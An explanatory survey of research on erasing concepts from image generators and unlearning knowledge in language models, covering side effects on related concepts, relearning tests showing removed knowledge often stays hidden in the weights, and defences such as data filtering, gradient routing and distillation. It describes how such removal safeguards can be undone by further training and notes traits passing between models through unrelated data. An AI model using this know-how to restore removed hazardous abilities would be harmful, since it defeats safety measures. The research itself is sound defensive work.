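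The low scores do not rule out proxies either, because setting features to negative strengths does more than delete them. Suppose a model answers correctly when an internal score is above 1, and that named features add 3 to this score while unnamed patterns add 2. Setting the named features to zero leaves a score of 2, so the model still answers correctly. Making them contribute −2 lowers the score to 0, and the model stops answering correctly even though the unnamed patterns are intact. This may be enough for a developer who only wants to stop the answers, but setting the features to exactly zero would better test whether other patterns could support the behaviour.

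### Where does "cat" end?

Experiments on image generators show how hard it is to separate even an everyday concept from related ones. These systems produce pictures from written prompts, and developers may want to remove nudity or a living artist's style from them. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) introduced EraseBench, a set of tests for how erasing one concept affects related ones. They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion and used CLIP to judge whether each picture matched its prompt. The table gives the share of pictures that passed after each method erased "cat".

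| Method | Cat | Kitten | British Shorthair | Lynx | Tiger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| ESD | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| UCE | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| MACE | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| AdvUnlearn | 0.19 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.99 |
| Receler | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.27 |

ESD fine-tunes the generator so that the word "cat" in a prompt affects the picture less. It removed most cats, but nearly half of the pictures of British Shorthairs, a breed of cat, were still recognisable. Receler adds small layers that block the concept and trains them against prompts designed to bring it back. It also removed British Shorthairs, along with most lynxes and tigers. Every method left pictures of houses and hot-air balloons unaffected, so the damage was concentrated in concepts similar to cats.

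Both kinds of mistake can arise if a method treats concepts according to how close their representations are to that of "cat". Suppose the representations of "British Shorthair" and "lynx" each have a cosine similarity of 0.6 with that of "cat". Deleting the "cat" direction leaves both with 80 percent of their original length. Changing the strength of the edit only determines whether both concepts are harmed or both are spared. To separate them, the method needs information about which animals people count as cats.

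Amara and colleagues tried to supply such information by listing related concepts for the model to keep, such as tigers and panthers. This preserved the listed animals better, but distortions remained, and cats gradually reappeared as the list grew. CLIP is an imperfect measure with shortcuts of its own, but a comparison by people also found damage. Eleven participants compared pictures of concepts that were meant to survive and generally preferred those from the unedited generator.

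Most of what survived in these experiments was the same knowledge, reached through different words. A model that could still draw a British Shorthair was using what it had learned about cats, rather than an unfamiliar substitute. The erasure had weakened the link between the word "cat" and the picture but left much of the ability to draw one. Such continued use can make a removal fail even if the model contains no unnamed proxies.

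Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, found similar problems across a wider range of objects and six erasure methods. Generators often still drew cars after "vehicle" was erased, and had trouble with red buses after "red car" was erased. Erasing "couch" could also move a property to the wrong object, so that a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced a blue plant. Removal worked better when they erased the narrower concepts one at a time than when they erased only the broad one or all the narrower ones together. That approach requires a list of everything the concept includes, which is easy to write for vehicles but hard for a pattern nobody has noticed.

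## Does a deleted concept return with further training?

Methods such as PISCES are forms of machine unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge or skills from a trained network without training a new one from scratch. Researchers usually test the result by asking the network about the removed subject. If it stops answering correctly, the knowledge may be gone, or it may remain in the network but not appear in its answers. Further training helps distinguish these cases, because hidden knowledge should return faster than a network could learn it for the first time.

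*K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for unlearning, divides the methods for language models into two families. Some leave the weights alone and alter the model's input or internal activity while it runs, which can silence an answer without changing the representation behind it. Others change the weights. Gradient difference, for example, trains the model to minimise

loss = −(penalty on the forget set) + α × (penalty on the retain set)

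where the forget set contains text about the unwanted subject, the retain set contains other text, and α sets the balance. RMU, one of the methods compared with PISCES, trains the model to give forget texts a representation that points in a random direction. A model can satisfy either objective by blocking its knowledge of the subject at one point, without losing it.

### A concept hidden by one number

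Samanta and colleagues showed that a small change can hide a concept in their autoencoders, where features A and B point in opposite directions. Each output is max(0, s + b), where s is a score calculated from the compressed numbers and b is a constant called the bias. If B's score is 0.5 when B is present and 0.2 when it is absent, a bias of −0.3 gives outputs of 0.2 and 0, so the output detects B. With a bias of −0.7, the output is 0 in both cases, although the score still distinguishes them.

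In 100 of these small networks, the researchers kept the encoder, which compresses the input, fixed and trained B's output to stay near zero. B's output then detected B with an AUC of 0.505. Restoring only B's bias to its earlier value raised the AUC to 0.815. Recovery was partial, and at a threshold that gave about 1 percent false alarms, the output detected 35.5 percent of inputs containing B. No proxy could have helped, because the features in these inputs occur independently of one another.

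A stronger output alone does not prove recovery. When Samanta and colleagues removed the minus sign from negative scores, B's output rose, but its AUC was 0.159, which means it responded more strongly to A than to B.

Restoring the bias had no effect when the encoder could also change during suppression. In 30 autoencoders trained this way, restoring the bias gave an AUC of 0.501, compared with 0.820 in matched networks with a fixed encoder. A linear probe of the compressed numbers scored 0.511. A more flexible probe, built from decision trees, still scored 0.722, down from 0.931 before suppression. Adding a little noise reduced that score to 0.502.

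B's signal faded mainly because it added error to the other outputs, not because of the penalty on B's own output. Training only the other 15 outputs, with B still present in the inputs, reduced the size of B's contribution from 0.2 to 0.0025. The 16 features share four numbers, so B's signal affects the other outputs. Suppose one of them has an error e without B, and B adds cξ to it, where ξ is B's deviation from its average and is independent of everything else. The average squared error is then E[e²] + c²Var(ξ), which is lowest when c is zero. If B had helped to predict the other features, as gender helps to predict occupation, the same training might have preserved it.

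### Retraining on some facts and testing others

If researchers retrain a language model on the facts they removed, they may be teaching it those facts again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by retraining on some of the removed facts and testing the model on others. In one experiment, they made a model unlearn the years of twentieth-century events, divided the events randomly into five groups, retrained it on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Learning that Pac-Man came out in 1980 does not teach a model when Juan Carlos became king of Spain. If the retrained model gives the correct year for his accession, it must have used information already in its weights.

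They define complete removal with mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Removal is complete when I(U(θ); Y) = 0, where θ is the weights before unlearning, U(θ) is the weights afterwards and Y is the correct answer to a question. For example, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from chance variation in training, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948.

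Deeb and Roger worked mainly with Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, and tried gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers. They measured a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For facts learned in pretraining, the rate was at least 88 percent for every method when unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on other material by no more than 5 percent. The removed years still returned when they applied RMU so heavily that accuracy on other material fell to 25 percent.

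The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing scores 25 percent on these four-choice questions. If the original model scored 80 percent, a model that had forgotten everything would still have a recovery rate of 31 percent. On the same assumption, a recovery rate of 88 percent means about 83 percent of the accuracy above guessing returned.

Several later studies support the conclusion that unlearning often hides knowledge. Samanta and colleagues cite 2026 work, including studies of language models and image classifiers, that found recoverable behaviour or internal signals after unlearning. The experiments below test other methods and subjects, but their language models have at most 6.9 billion weights, so none is larger than Llama 3.

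### Was the concept hidden, or did the model rebuild it?

A model might also use proxies to rebuild a concept that unlearning had removed. Deeb and Roger's design rules out reteaching, but it doesn't fully separate hidden facts from rebuilt ones. A model that can no longer give the year Juan Carlos became king may still contain the facts that Franco died in 1975 and that Juan Carlos succeeded him. Retraining on other dates could uncover the missing year or lead the model to infer it from those two facts.

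Deeb and Roger removed that ambiguity by teaching the model random birth years for made-up names, then unlearning them. Most of the birth years returned after RMU, but the recovery rate was below 35 percent after gradient difference or training on wrong answers. Accuracy must therefore also have been below 35 percent, close to the 31.2 percent they measured for a model that had never seen the birth years.

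One would expect that contrast if proxies had helped to restore the real-world facts. Deeb and Roger suspect instead that fine-tuning adds new facts superficially, which makes them easy to remove. The result may also be fragile. In an earlier version of the dataset, a few names accidentally appeared twice with different birthdays, and retraining did recover the information.

Another of their experiments shows that hidden facts can return without proxies. They taught the model the birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half, so the information was still in the weights. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 percent, and retraining raised it to 83 percent.

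Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, isolated traces in the weights in a different way. They trained one model with 100 million weights on English and Korean, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle's outputs on both languages until the two behaved almost identically. For comparison, they trained a network with random initial weights to do the same.

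When all three models then trained on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster than the fresh network and the oracle, which learned at nearly the same speed. A similar experiment, in which the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same pattern. All the models had learned the retained skills, so proxies in those skills can't explain the difference. The formerly bilingual model must have kept traces of its Korean training, though the experiment doesn't show whether people could name them.

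O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that removed knowledge returned after training on ordinary text about other subjects. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights, some on normal data and some on data filtered to exclude text about certain dangerous areas of biology. They also applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on text about those areas, to a normally trained model. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly undid the circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' scores. The filtered models had the same general knowledge, so the knowledge that returned in the circuit-broken model had almost certainly been hidden rather than rebuilt.

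A model trained on data filtered to remove a concept makes a good control because it has learned possible proxies for the concept but not the concept itself. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) compared how fast models with 254 million weights relearned biology. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU needed 13 million tokens of biology text to match an ordinary model, while a model trained on Wikipedia without its biology articles needed 85 million. Most of the quick recovery after RMU therefore came from biology knowledge still in the weights.

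When the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, the model needed 92 million tokens to rebuild its knowledge of biology, only 8 percent more than when the filter removed biology alone. Those subjects are the most obvious source of proxies for biology, yet they hardly helped the model. Even this small difference might not be due to proxies, since articles about medicine probably contain some biology that the narrower filter missed.

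A deleted skill may be easier to rebuild when it shares parts with other skills. In *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024), an autoencoder trained on half of the ten handwritten digits could represent the other half well enough to reconstruct them with little error. Digits share strokes and curves, so the network could learn what it needed to represent the missing five from the other five.

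### Keeping a subject out of the training data

Before training, O'Brien and colleagues filtered the text in two steps. They first flagged the roughly 8 percent of documents that contained at least two technical terms from a list. They then used a small classifier to select which of those to discard. In the strictest version, they discarded every flagged document.

The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of further training on text about the removed subject, more than ten times as much as models treated with the best post-training methods could resist. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, because filtering had left their general reading skills intact. Circuit breaking made them less able to use such information, but no combination of defences withstood both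 further training and information in the prompt.

On the multiple-choice test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. To keep this shortcut from distorting their results, the researchers dropped questions that three other models could answer from the choices alone, and added a version of the test in which the model cannot compare the choices. Some attempts to restore the knowledge by altering filtered models' internal activity raised their scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the other. The researchers suspect that the models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. A proxy can therefore raise a test score and make deleted knowledge seem to return when it has not.

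Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens instead of whole documents from the training data. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In one version, medical tokens stayed in the input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the stricter version, they replaced the medical tokens with a blank marker.

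With the stricter filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With whole documents filtered, the equivalent figure was only about one-thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew. If large models could easily rebuild medicine from biology and other neighbouring subjects, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models should have narrowed. The filtered models still improved at medical text as they grew, but more slowly than the unfiltered ones. That improvement could come from some rebuilding or from medical tokens that the filter missed.

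Larger models needed less further training, as a share of their original training, to regain the removed knowledge. This held for both filtered and unlearned models, but the share fell more steeply with size after unlearning with RMU. At 1.8 billion weights, a model unlearned with RMU needed one-thirteenth as many tokens to recover as one trained with the strict token filter. These results are evidence that removal is easier to undo in larger models, but not that stranger proxies are the reason.

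A model can also contain residual information about a concept without having the corresponding ability. A linear probe could distinguish medical from non-medical tokens in the filtered models almost as well as in the normal ones, but it was much worse at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the probe mainly detected whether tokens were familiar, which requires no medical knowledge.

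### Giving a concept its own place

Gradient routing leaves the unwanted text in the training data but controls which weights learn from it. Cloud and colleagues added extra units to a small language model and directed most of what it learned from stories about forests and trees into those units. After training, they deleted the units and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. They tested the approach on models with up to 0.7 billion weights.

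The method can also capture related patterns that nobody has labelled. In a model with 303 million weights, Cloud and colleagues directed what the model learned about the token "California" into one number of its representations. The tokens most strongly associated with that number included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not directed there. This could help remove unnamed proxies, but only those that the network learns in the same place as the named concept. The inclusion of "Oregon" suggests that the method can also remove knowledge that should be kept.

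Shilov and colleagues used a stricter version. Text about the unwanted subject changed only a reserved set of weights, and text known to be about other subjects passed through the network with those weights set to zero, so the network learned to process it without them. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights for biology, the model needed 92 million tokens to relearn the subject, as many as the model trained with the broadest filter.

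*Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, a summary of a 2026 workshop paper, describes a toy autoencoder that reconstructs colours. Its method reserves a direction in the representation instead of a set of weights. During training, an added penalty pulled some examples of red towards that direction. Deleting the weights for the direction removed red but also damaged cyan, because the network had used the direction for other colours too.

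The researchers then added a second penalty that pushed all colours away from the direction early in training, so that red could later occupy it alone. Deleting the direction then removed red with no measurable damage to unrelated colours such as cyan. This avoids the entangled directions for which Samanta and colleagues calculated the minimum distortion. However, the summary includes no relearning test, so further training might still teach the network to represent red in its remaining dimensions. Nobody has shown that the method works in a language model.

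### Copying an unlearned model into a fresh one

Lee and colleagues' experiment with English and Korean suggests that distillation could avoid passing on hidden traces of a deleted concept. In distillation, a new student network learns to imitate a teacher's outputs. If the teacher has undergone unlearning, the student learns its remaining abilities without inheriting its weights. Traits can still pass from teacher to student through seemingly unrelated text, but mainly when both have the same starting weights, so giving the student different ones is a sensible precaution.

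After distillation, the students relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than their teachers, and some were about as slow as models trained on filtered data. This resistance depended on how well the original unlearning worked. In the arithmetic experiment, RMU left the teacher with 6.8 percent accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62 percent on addition and subtraction. That teacher's student resisted relearning less than the students of better teachers did.

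To save computing power, Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the old weights instead of replacing them completely:

new weights = (1 − α) × old weights + αβ × random noise

They then repaired the damaged network by training it to imitate the unlearned teacher. Two settings, α and β, control the damage. When α is 0, the network is left unchanged, and when both are 1, it starts from scratch. Higher values of α slowed relearning, but the repair took more computing power. In the language experiment, resistance to relearning rose roughly in proportion to the computing power used.

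The results were weaker on Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. The procedure made hazardous knowledge harder to restore but lowered accuracy on a broad exam-style test by 4.88 percent, and other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues think they trained the model too little after damaging it, since they used only 0.015 percent as much text as was used in its original training.

### What someone has to label

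The table compares the approaches by cost and by how much of the unwanted subject a person or classifier must identify. Filtering and gradient routing must be used when a model is first trained, so a developer who later wants to remove another subject must retrain the model from scratch.

| Approach | Labels needed | Cost | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering (O'Brien and colleagues) | A term list and classifier for all training text | Less than 1% of training computation | 6.9 billion weights |
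| Token filtering (Rathi and Radford) | A classifier for every token | A small fraction of training computation | 1.8 billion |
| Gradient routing (Shilov and colleagues) | Part of the training text; missed examples do less harm | About 6% slower learning of general knowledge | 254 million |
| Distillation (Lee and colleagues) | About 0.01% of training data | 60–80% of retraining from scratch | 2 billion |
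| Anchored concept | About 83 examples, or 0.09% | Longer training; no estimate for large models | Toy autoencoder |

These methods need few labels, but people still have to specify which concept to look for. For their token filter, Rathi and Radford used 600 medical features from a sparse autoencoder to label a sample of text, then used those labels to train a classifier that needs less compute. This saves people from labelling tokens by hand, but they still have to name medicine as the subject.

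Even a good classifier misses some text, and a model may need very little of it to learn the unwanted skill. Rathi and Radford note that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents. A filter also leaves in text that doesn't mention the subject but still helps a model learn the skill, much as a model picked up a preference for owls from the number lists.

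Gradient routing offers some protection against missed examples because, once the network has begun to use the reserved weights for a subject, unlabelled text on that subject can still change mainly those weights. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training models on English and Spanish children's stories, with some of the Spanish labels hidden, and trying to remove Spanish. Filtering became much less effective when even a little Spanish went unlabelled, while gradient routing deteriorated more slowly. As model size increased from 8 to 64 million weights, less of the unlabelled Spanish leaked into the other weights. That is the opposite of what the scale link predicts, but all of these models were tiny.
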